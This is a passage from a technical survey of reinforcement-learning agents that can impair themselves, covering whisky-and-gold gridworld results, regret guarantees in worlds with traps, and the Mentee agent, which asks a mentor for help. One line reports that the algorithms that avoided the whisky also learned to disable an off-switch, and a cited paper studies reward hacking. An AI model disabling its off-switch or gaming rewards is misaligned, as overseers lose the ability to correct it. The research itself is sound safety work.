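The standard test of this difference comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small grid worlds that each isolate one safety problem. In the whisky-and-gold task, an agent moves one cell at a time towards a gold coin. Each step gives a reward of −1, the coin gives 50, and the episode ends at the coin or after 100 steps. A flask of whisky on the way gives 5. Drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate, the probability that a random move replaces the one it chose, from 0.2 to 0.9. Since one in four random moves matches the chosen one, the agent then makes its chosen move about a third of the time ($0.1+0.9/4=0.325$). The agent can observe whether it has drunk, so it has a chance to adapt.

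Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, for a million steps, and it learned to drink the whisky, which raises its exploration rate. When they replaced its Q-learning update with Sarsa's, it learned to walk around the whisky. They left out their other agent, A2C, because it has no exploration rate.

The failure was less typical of Rainbow than it sounds. Rainbow normally uses a target that adds up the rewards from several steps before relying on an estimate. Leike and colleagues switched this feature off because, with three-step targets, the agent soon learned to avoid the whisky. A three-step target assumes the best choice only once every three steps and counts the two moves in between as they actually happened, which included enough of the agent's real behavior to teach it to avoid the drink.

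The experiment suggested that on-policy algorithms notice self-inflicted damage and off-policy algorithms miss it. That explanation turned out to be too simple.

### Which next action the update uses

When something alters an agent's actions, "the next action" can mean either the action the agent's own rule picks or the one the agent executes. Langlois and Everitt therefore distinguish two versions of Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's rule, and empirical Sarsa uses the executed action. Both are on-policy, and they give the same answer as long as nothing interferes with the agent.

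Langlois and Everitt compared them with Q-learning and with an evolution strategy, which tries whole policies and moves towards those that earn more in total. They used a smaller version of whisky and gold, four cells wide and two high. Uniformly random moves do little harm on so small a grid, so they biased the drunken moves away from the gold: 40% down, 40% left and 10% in each of the other directions. A random move still replaced the agent's choice 90% of the time. The third column of the table shows each algorithm applied to the drinker with $q=0.5$, and the last shows the result on the grid, which was the same in every training run.

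| Algorithm | What it assumes about later steps | Long-run value of the drink (abstaining is worth 10) | Did it learn to drink the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action | 12 | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The action its own rule picks | 12 | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action it executes | 9.5 | No |
| Evolution strategy | Nothing, since it compares total rewards | 9.5 | No |

Whether an agent avoids the whisky depends on whether the executed actions enter its value estimate. Being on-policy does not protect it, since Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still drinks the whisky. Sensitivity to executed actions is harmful in an off-switch task, where the two algorithms that avoided the whisky also learned to disable the switch.

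The theorems behind these results hold for any alteration of the agent's actions, even one that depends on its whole policy. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge with probability 1 to the values an agent would compute by planning as if nothing could alter its actions. For a fixed policy, the target values of empirical Sarsa are the true values under the policy actually followed. These are the realistic values, even though the agent has no model of its own behavior and doesn't need to be told how the drink affects it.

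Empirical Sarsa still assumes that its current action will be executed. It picks the action that would be best if executed, so it accounts for alterations to its future actions but not to the current one. Self-AIXI makes the same assumption. The evolution strategy doesn't, because it compares policies only by the reward they received, but in one of the experiments it needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other algorithms.

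The convergence results also require the agent to keep executing every action in every state. An agent can normally ensure this by sometimes choosing at random, but an impaired agent may not execute the action it chooses. If an override always blocks an action, the agent can't learn that action's value, however much it explores.

Empirical Sarsa may also have nothing to converge to, because there may be no policy that is best by its own estimates. Langlois and Everitt give an example with three actions and a discount factor of 0.9. One action is worth 2, another is worth −2, and the third gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. An override replaces the third action with the bad one, but only if the agent's policy picks the third with certainty. As long as the policy is less than certain, the third action is worth at least $1+0.9\cdot 2=2.8$ and looks best, so the agent should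 always pick it. But if the agent always picks it, the override makes it worth $1-0.9\cdot 2=-0.8$, so the agent should never pick it.

### A drink that never wears off

In whisky and gold, the agent starts every episode sober, so it can get drunk hundreds of times and still use what it has learned. *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, a master's thesis by Miles (2021), removes this reset. Its grids are ten cells square, with random walls, a goal and a flask of whisky. Drinking the whisky permanently raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, and reaching the goal returns the agent to its starting cell without undoing this. Q-learning did badly over 20,000 steps, as the theorems would suggest.

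Miles compared it with an agent that tests modifications on a copy of itself. When this agent notices a cell that would modify it, it creates a copy, lets the copy take the modification, and watches the copy's reward for a fixed time. It accepts the modification only if the copy does better than the agent had been doing. This agent usually stayed sober and also picked up improvements, such as longer legs that let it move two cells at a time. In one run it drank, because the copy happened to do well while drunk. It consistently refused a camera that would have let it see further, because the extra detail slowed the copy's learning and the trial ended before the benefit appeared.

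The design relies on the generous assumptions that the agent can recognise a modifying cell before entering it and can make and delete copies. Under those assumptions, it shows that an agent can learn about damage from experience without being damaged itself, even if it otherwise uses Q-learning.

Two variants help separate the kinds of harm. In one, Miles added coffee, which lowers the exploration rate back to 0.05. Q-learning then earned much more, and Miles concludes that it had learned to drink the coffee and avoid the whisky. This seems to conflict with the analysis above, since Q-learning's targets don't include the benefit of a lower exploration rate. A drunken agent that occasionally reached the coffee by chance would also earn more. In the other variant, a cell with soap wipes the agent's table of estimates. Q-learning can't learn to avoid the soap because touching it erases what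 the agent learned, whereas the copying agent keeps its own table and does avoid it.

### Tests with language models

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, later tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on the whisky and gold task. The instructions described the whisky only as an item worth 5 and did not mention any loss of control. Each model wrote out its whole route in advance. If the route crossed the item, random moves replaced 90% of the steps that followed.

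Walking around the item takes six steps and scores 44. The direct route is two steps shorter and includes the bonus, so an agent that kept control would score 51. Models with a fixed prompt went for the item every time and scored about 1, and asking them to reason step by step made no difference. In another condition, the model reviewed three episodes and their rewards after each round and wrote rules for itself. After one round, it avoided the item and typically scored 44. Adding an explicit danger warning didn't improve on this.

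The reviewing model saw the actual rewards that followed the drink, as empirical Sarsa does, and drew the right conclusion from very few episodes. The models with fixed prompts carried nothing over from one episode to the next, so their failure shows a lack of memory more than a faulty way of valuing actions. Gallego ran only three random seeds per condition. A model could also get the same score whether it understood that the drink took away its control or had only noticed that routes through that cell end badly. The difference would matter in a new setting with a different drink.

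Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models a text version of the task without describing the goal or the rewards. They report average scores between 43.8 and 47.9 and call the task nearly solved. The highest score, from GPT-5-mini, is suspicious because no route that avoids the whisky can score more than 44, if the layout is the one Gallego describes. An average of 47.9 would fit a model that drank in about half of its episodes without losing control, which could happen if the whisky didn't randomise the model's moves. In the original task the whisky changes the agent's exploration rate, and a language model has no exploration rate unless the experimenters supply one. The scores are therefore weak evidence about self-impairment. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but on four of the other grid worlds.

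### When the environment responds to the policy

Sarsa correctly estimates the value of a drink that randomises later actions. But an agent can estimate the value of every action correctly and still end up with a poor policy if its environment responds to the policy itself. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study how algorithms that estimate action values behave in such environments.

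Bell and colleagues' central result is that if a learner's policy converges, it must converge to a ratifiable one. Ratifiability is an idea from philosophical decision theory. A policy is ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes is at least as good as any alternative, given that the environment is responding to that policy. The proof assumes that the learner eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimated value, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Suppose the policy had converged, but some other action was better than one it was still taking. Once its estimates were accurate, the learner would switch to the better action, so the policy could not have converged.

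Newcomb's problem shows how this can go wrong. In their version, the transparent box holds 5, and the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with the same probability $p$ that the agent's policy gives to taking that box alone. The two actions and the policy as a whole are then worth

$$\text{one box: } 10p,\qquad \text{both boxes: } 10p+5,\qquad \text{policy: } p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(10p+5)=5+5p .$$

The best policy is to set $p=1$ and always take one box, for 10. But taking both boxes is worth 5 more at every $p$. A learner that starts at $p=0.9$ finds that one box yields 9 on average and both yield 14, so it takes both more often. As $p$ falls, the predictor fills the opaque box less often and both estimates fall together, with the gap between them unchanged. The learner ends at $p=0$ with a reward of 5. Its estimates are correct throughout. They answer a question about actions, and the reward depends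 on the policy. (The infra-Bayesian learner in the 2026 Newcomb experiment compared policies, which is why it could take one box.)

The guest at the party can make the same mistake, although this example applies the theorem and does not come from the paper. Suppose that the host offers a second glass to one drinker in ten, that the guest answers while he is still in control, and that the glass is worth 1 to him and has no other effect. By then the host has already poured the first drink, so accepting is better by 1 whatever the guest's policy is. A guest who learns by Sarsa and keeps exploring will therefore learn to accept, and the host will pour him the strong drink. He values drinking at $7.5+0.1=7.6$, so he abstains and gets 10, although drinking and refusing the second glass would have been worth 11. A Q-learning guest who records executed actions does worse. He values drinking at 12.1,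 so he drinks and gets 7.6. The theorem doesn't cover him, because his estimates never become accurate.

A learner that stops exploring can avoid this outcome. Without enough exploration, the theorem requires only that the actions the learner keeps taking be equally good, and any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition. An agent could therefore get the full 10 by luck, if a few bad results from taking both boxes led it to settle on one box.

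A ratifiable policy can be the best one. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there. If escaping is worth 10 and dying 0, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy and is worth 5. Bell and colleagues show that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the agent's policy, but many learners can't reach it. An agent that goes to its favourite city 90% of the time and the other city 10% of the time is easy to predict, so its policy is worth only $2\cdot 0.9\cdot 0.1\cdot 10=1.8$. As its favourite keeps failing, it switches to the other city, then back again. Death can always predict the current favourite, even though the agent may visit both cities equally often in the long run.

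Softmax learners, which choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value, can mix actions. In a variant where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, the best policy is to go there two thirds of the time, and softmax learners reliably found it in experiments if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem where softmax learners never settle. Its only ratifiable policy is an even mix of three actions, and when the learners get near that mix, each update tends to push them away from it.

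A learner could avoid these problems by estimating the value of a policy as a whole, as the evolution strategy does with its trial runs. Bell and colleagues mention research on predicting a policy's value from its description, but say it is unclear how practical this is. The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of states, so an agent can't try them all.

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-Reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Samuel Alexander and colleagues propose a way to measure how well agents cope with such environments. They define extended environments, which can simulate the agent and base rewards on what it would do in situations that never arise. The host who never offers the second glass is one example. They suggest scoring an agent by its weighted average performance across all well-behaved extended environments, reasoning that an agent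 can't do well in many of them without taking its own hypothetical behavior into account. The score depends on the weights, so two reasonable weightings could rank the same agents differently.

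## What can be guaranteed when exploration can be lost

A good average score across many environments can hide a disaster in one of them. Learning theorists therefore usually look for a guarantee that holds in every environment the agent might face. They state it in terms of regret, the value an agent loses in comparison with the best policy for its true environment. Over $N$ rounds with rewards $r_1,\ldots,r_N$, the regret of a policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is

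$$\mathrm{Reg}_N(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\Big].$$

The comparison is with an agent that knows $\mu$ from the start, so an agent that has to learn about its environment almost always has some regret. What matters is whether the regret is small relative to a long life. A class of environments is learnable if there are policies $\pi_N$, chosen without knowing which environment is the true one, such that $\mathrm{Reg}_N(\pi_N,\mu)/N$ goes to zero for every $\mu$ in the class as $N$ grows. (In discounted problems, $\gamma$ approaching 1 takes the place of a growing $N$.)

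Bandits, in which the agent faces the same choice every round, are always learnable. The agent can pull the arm that has given the best rewards so far and try the others less and less often. Each mistake affects only one round, and the agent can correct it in the next. Environments with a finite number of states are also learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other.

One trap that the agent can't knowingly avoid is enough to rule out any such guarantee. Kosoy shows this in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* with two environments. In the first, action A leads to a high reward (say 1) in every later round, and action B leads to 0 forever. In the second, the rewards are swapped. Over $N$ rounds, a policy that takes A with probability $p$ has regret $(1-p)N$ in the first environment and $pN$ in the second. These add up to $N$, so the policy has regret of at least $N/2$ in one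 of the environments, and nothing it learns afterwards can reduce it. Kosoy counts harmful self-modification as a trap, because the agent can't undo it later.

### A drink the agent can refuse

A trap that the agent can recognise is much less of a problem. For example, an agent might play $N$ rounds with two levers, one that gives a reward of 1 each round and one that gives nothing. Someone offers it a drink once, before the first round. The drink gives a reward of 2, but afterwards the agent can only keep pulling whichever lever it pulls first. The agent knows all of this except which lever gives the reward.

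An agent that knows which lever pays does best by drinking and pulling that lever, for a total of $N+2$. An agent that doesn't know can abstain, try one lever, and switch if it pays nothing. It then gets at least $N-1$, which is at most 3 less than the best total. If it drinks instead, it has to guess, and a wrong guess leaves it with only the 2 from the drink, which is $N$ less than the best total.

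Because $3/N$ goes to zero, these two environments form a learnable class, even though one of the available actions permanently ends exploration. The agent gets this guarantee by giving up a drink that would have been worth taking if it had known the right lever. An agent that considered each lever equally likely to be the right one would make the same choice for any $N$ above 5, because abstaining is worth $N-\tfrac12$ on average and drinking is worth $2+\tfrac N2$.

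The guarantee depends on refusing the drink losing little reward. If the drink gave a reward of 0.5 in every round instead of 2 at the start, the best policy would earn $1.5N$. Refusing could then lose $0.5N+1$ and drinking could still lose $N$, so no policy would keep the loss small relative to $N$.

It also depends on the agent knowing which action to refuse. Suppose the agent must drink from one of two identical bottles before it plays. One is harmless, the other makes it keep pulling whichever lever it pulls first, and drinking from either pays nothing. There are four possible environments, and the best policy earns $N$ in each. Whichever bottle the agent picks and whichever lever it pulls first, there is an environment in which that bottle impairs it and that lever pays nothing, so it loses all $N$.

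Tossing a coin for both choices helps a little. A quarter of the time the agent gets stuck on the worthless lever and loses $N$, and a quarter of the time it wastes one round before switching. Its expected loss is $(N+1)/4$ in every environment. No policy has a smaller worst-case expected loss, because $(N+1)/4$ is the lowest possible average over the four environments. The agent therefore loses about a quarter of what it could have earned, however long it plays.

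A safe way to test the bottles would restore the guarantee. For example, the agent in Miles's thesis could let a copy of itself drink first. If testing a bottle takes two rounds of play, the agent's loss is again at most 3.

### Where the comparison starts

An agent stuck on the worthless lever has lost $N$ compared with what was possible at the start. But we can also measure its regret from the present history onwards, against the best it could still do. That regret is zero because every continuation open to the agent earns nothing, so by this standard it now acts perfectly, even though its own actions left it stuck.

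The result is zero only if the impairment counts as part of the environment, so that a continuation is a plan of intended actions. If the ideal policy could choose executed actions instead, it would pull the other lever, and the impaired agent would have a regret of 1 in every remaining round. Regret measured this way reflects the damage, but it compares the agent with a policy that does something the agent no longer can.

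Theorists use the present history as the starting point when they want a standard that agents can meet in a world with traps. In the definitions that Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) use in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\;\to\;0\quad\text{with probability 1},$$

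where $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$ and $V^{*}_{\nu}$ is the best value still attainable. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so do the values after rescaling. A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. With two ordinary levers, a strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling the worse one goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent may go back to it now and then, as long as those pulls make up a vanishing share of the total.

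Learnability and asymptotic optimality use different limits. Learnability lets the agent's lifetime grow but always makes the comparison from the start of that lifetime, so an early disaster always counts. In asymptotic optimality, the comparison starts from the agent's current time and moves forward as time passes, so past losses drop out.

### Agents that never stop exploring

Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it can still be harmful. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. They prove that if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent lives in a world that satisfies one further assumption, then each event, with probability 1, either happens or stops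 being accessible.

The event they have in mind is the agent's destruction. They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem covers every event. They mention one possible definition, a complete loss of control in which observations and rewards no longer depend on what the agent does.

The proof relies on the agent having to do well in a wide range of environments. Suppose the agent tried some course of action a few times and then never again. There is a computable environment that is identical to the true one up to that point, but in which one more try would bring maximal reward forever. The agent would miss this reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in that environment. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try everything infinitely often. If each try has at least an $\varepsilon$ chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $n$ separate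 tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

The further assumption is that the true world contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never gets close to the maximum of 1. An agent that already received nearly maximal rewards would have little to gain from trying anything else. A similar theorem for weakly optimal agents covers only events for which the opportunity recurs in a fixed share of all steps.

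The theorem applies to impairment, for example to an agent with a bottle on its shelf every evening. Each glass carries a 1% risk of permanent loss of control. The agent may be nearly certain that drinking is a mistake, and may drink less and less often, but it can't stop altogether, because the next glass might bring maximal reward forever. After 500 glasses, its chance of still being in control is below 1%.

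The agent might also pour the bottle away first, which makes the event inaccessible without causing any harm. So for any single danger, the theorem allows a harmless outcome. Cohen and colleagues call the agent "incapacitated" when it no longer has any way to destroy itself. They point out that a person or an autopilot in that position must have lost much of its normal ability, though the description wouldn't suit a chess program that never had a way to harm itself.

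The theorem covers every agent that is optimal in this sense across all computable environments, including Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. Thompson sampling repeatedly draws an environment at random from the agent's beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. BayesExp and Inq explore when they expect to learn a lot. All three try everything, even if the world does contain a heaven. An agent with a narrower class of hypotheses can avoid this. In the example with the levers and a single drink, the abstaining agent soon acts optimally and never takes the risk, because it has ruled out any world in which the drink leads to something better.

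AIXI considers every computable environment but is not asymptotically optimal, because it may decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has a safe action worth 0.5 a step and an uncertain action. The uncertain action either gives no reward forever or gives none until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the reward never coming, and considers early switches more likely than late ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the first step is worth at least 0.5875, so a Bayesian agent does explore early on. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the reward will never come. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, less than the safe action, so it never tries again.

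If the reward was going to start at step 101, the agent will never find it, just as the swimmer never learns that he can swim. Cohen and colleagues still consider AIXI's behaviour reasonable, given their theorem. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and didn't try, but it bothered him that he would never find out.

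### Borrowing someone else's caution

Cohen and colleagues survey many methods that researchers have proposed for safe exploration. An agent can penalise risk, maximise its worst-case performance over a range of plausible dynamics, or practise in a simulator. It can restrict itself to actions it can probably reverse, which would rule out any drink whose effects never wear off. It can also learn from a teacher, by copying demonstrations or asking for help in unfamiliar situations.

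Most of these methods come without a guarantee for environments in general, so Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that has one. Mentee never explores on its own initiative. At each step it estimates how much it would learn by letting a mentor choose its actions for a while, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it takes whatever action looks best by its current beliefs. Its prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so the probability of handing over goes to zero. In the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would:

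$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\ \Big(V^{\text{Mentee}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\text{mentor}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Big)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{with probability 1}.$$

The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but Mentee's hypotheses must include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy. Mentee must also give little weight to rewards beyond some fixed distance into the future, as an agent with a constant discount factor does.

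Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee on 10-by-10 grids. Each cell had a one in five chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor had the locations of the traps and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and each of the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

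The formal guarantee is weaker than it may appear, because it again compares Mentee with the mentor only from the present history onward. If Mentee picks the wrong bottle while acting on its own beliefs, the mentor could do no better from there, and the inequality still holds. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that Mentee could still destroy itself by generalising badly. A mentor is also of limited use after some kinds of damage. For example, a fault between the agent's choices and its movements will garble the mentor's choices too.

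An earlier result by Kosoy, which Cohen and colleagues describe, bounds regret itself. It applies to environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret is finite. In the two-bottle problem, this agent would wait to see which bottle the mentor drank from. The method doesn't work in environments where the agent may never see the same state twice.

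Another option is for the mentor to watch and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognise the danger. But people avoid many dangerous courses of action only because they never think of them, and they might not recognise such a plan as dangerous if an agent came up with it.

### Weaker guarantees for worlds with traps

Kosoy wants to keep guarantees that hold in each environment separately. A Bayes-optimal agent does as well as possible on average across many possible worlds, weighted by its prior. But it lives in only one of them, and we can't infer from its average performance how well it will do there. She also connects these guarantees to what learning means, since on her account an agent has learned a fact when it acts optimally given that fact.

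If a class of environments isn't learnable, Bayes-optimality is the obvious standard to fall back on. It is easy to reach in the example with the bottles, where either bottle will do. But in general, approximating the Bayes-optimal policy when there are traps is NP-hard, even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses, so probably no efficient method always works. Traps therefore make it hard for the agent to compute what to do, as well as for anyone else to say what it should have learned.

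For the practical problem, Kosoy suggests looking for algorithms guaranteed to achieve some fixed fraction of the Bayes-optimal value. Such guarantees exist for many other NP-hard problems.

Her proposal for the theoretical problem is the expanding safety envelope. The agent starts with some actions that it knows to be safe. By exploring them, it may discover that other actions are safe too, and exploring those may reveal still more. We compare its long-run performance with that of the best policy that uses only the safe actions it could have discovered this way. For example, suppose an agent with the two bottles can also drink water while it watches the other guests. If someone else drinks from each bottle, it can find out which one is harmless. If nobody does, it keeps to water, and we don't count the missed bottle against it.

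This doesn't help an agent that must drink from one of the bottles immediately, because it has no safe action to start from. An agent with a rich set of hypotheses has a similar problem, because it can rarely be certain that any action is safe. Kosoy suggests that the guarantee could begin whenever the agent's beliefs come close to a state in which it can discover safe actions step by step. But this guarantee would also start from a later history, so it would ignore any damage the agent had already done to itself.

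Her third idea, metacognitive agents, addresses the practical problem. Besides acting on the world, a metacognitive agent can run any program and observe the output. It forms beliefs about computations the same way it forms beliefs about the world. A mistake in the world may be irreversible, but running a program usually does no lasting harm, so the agent can safely learn about computations by trial and error. It then uses what it has learned to approximate the Bayes-optimal plan, and perhaps to improve how it learns.

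Such an agent could work out in advance what each of its hypotheses implies about a drink, but it could not learn by computation alone which of two identical bottles was the harmless one. The approach also assumes that computing is mostly free of side effects and that the agent can trust the outputs. The first assumption fails in Soares's Heating Up game, where heat from the agent's computations can destroy the prizes. The second fails if radiation has already damaged the agent's computer.

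### What infra-Bayesian regret leaves open

Infra-Bayesian agents have their own version of regret. For a hypothesis $\Theta$ (a belief function, which gives a set of possibilities for each policy), the regret of $\pi$ is the gap between the best guarantee that any policy could have and the guarantee that $\pi$ has:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\Theta)=\max_{\pi'}\ \underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Theta(\pi')}[u]\;-\;\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Theta(\pi)}[u].$$

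An ordinary environment is a special case of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, so the two environments with actions A and B rule out a guarantee here as well. Much stronger guarantees are possible without traps. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, with Appel as first author, extends a very general theory of regret to infra-Bayesian hypotheses. Its bounds improve on earlier ones for a type of bandit and for reinforcement learning with a finite table of states, but it doesn't address how much computation the agent needs.

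Putting all four environments into a single hypothesis, without assigning them probabilities, doesn't make the agent with the two bottles any safer. If it has a coin that the environment can't predict, its best guarantee is $(3N-1)/4$, which it gets by tossing the coin for the bottle and again for the lever. An agent that does this has no infra-Bayesian regret, but it still ends up with nothing a quarter of the time, as before. A vaguer hypothesis makes zero regret easier to achieve because it lowers the value that regret is measured against.

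Critics have found a similar weakness that doesn't involve traps. Their example is an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. Under infra-Bayesian regret bounds, it might still touch the stove when something unexpectedly good happens. To see why, suppose a drinker knows that the good act pays 10 and the bad act 0. He also gets other income every evening, but knows only that it is never negative. If he always does the good act, he is guaranteed 10 an evening. He has the same guarantee if he does the bad act whenever his other income was above 10 the evening before, and the good act otherwise. He then does the bad act only after receiving more than the 10 he will lose, so the worst case is still an environment that gives him nothing extra.

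The strange policy therefore has zero regret under this hypothesis. If his other income is 20 every evening, he does the bad act every evening after the first and gets 20 instead of 30. He has learned a fact about the two acts, but his guarantee still lets him ignore it whenever the rest of the world is better than the worst case.

Adding hypotheses can exclude this particular failure. For example, the strange policy has a large regret under the hypothesis that other income is always at least 20. Finding a set that excludes all such failures is harder. A hypothesis about average income has to specify a period, and a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad evenings will eventually violate it, whatever the period. Averaging over the agent's whole life doesn't work either, because the hypothesis would then change with the discount factor, while learnability requires it to stay fixed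 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

One reply is that a sensible algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis gave it a reason to. That seems right, but it is a claim about particular algorithms and doesn't follow from a regret bound alone. A second reply is that an agent with rich enough hypotheses can never be sure that touching the stove has no hidden benefit, so it has to keep checking. This may be unavoidable for stoves, but it would be a bad habit for an agent whose mistakes could disable it. Ordinary regret bounds have the same gap for environments outside the agent's hypotheses, though a partial hypothesis such as "every second digit is 0" closes some of it.

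### A trap that costs only reward

Aryal and colleagues tested how an infra-Bayesian learner handles a dangerous option. Their bandit has two arms, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is better. The world may be safe, or it may be risky, in which case each pull of the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better but doesn't assign any to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents assign probabilities to both.

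| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always take the action with the highest expected value. In the mostly risky setting, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the correct prior and far better than one whose prior is badly wrong. Thompson sampling hardly helps the Bayesian with the wrong prior, which still has a catastrophe rate of 0.645.

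Caution leads to high regret when the world is mostly safe. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent seems to learn which arm gives more reward and then avoid it in case that arm has a trap. The experiment therefore shows a trade-off more than a general advantage. Aryal and colleagues also acknowledge that their regret bounds remain linear, so the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

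The figures also suggest that the misinformed Bayesian keeps pulling the trapped arm, at least until its first catastrophe. They are consistent with runs of about 100 rounds in which that arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. An agent that pulled it every time would have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, close to the observed 0.650. A loss of 1,000 is impossible in a safe world, so after the first one the agent knows the world is risky and can switch arms.

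The agent can switch because this trap reduces its reward but leaves the agent itself intact. If the first catastrophe had instead locked the agent into the trapped arm, it would have learned the same fact but been unable to act on it.
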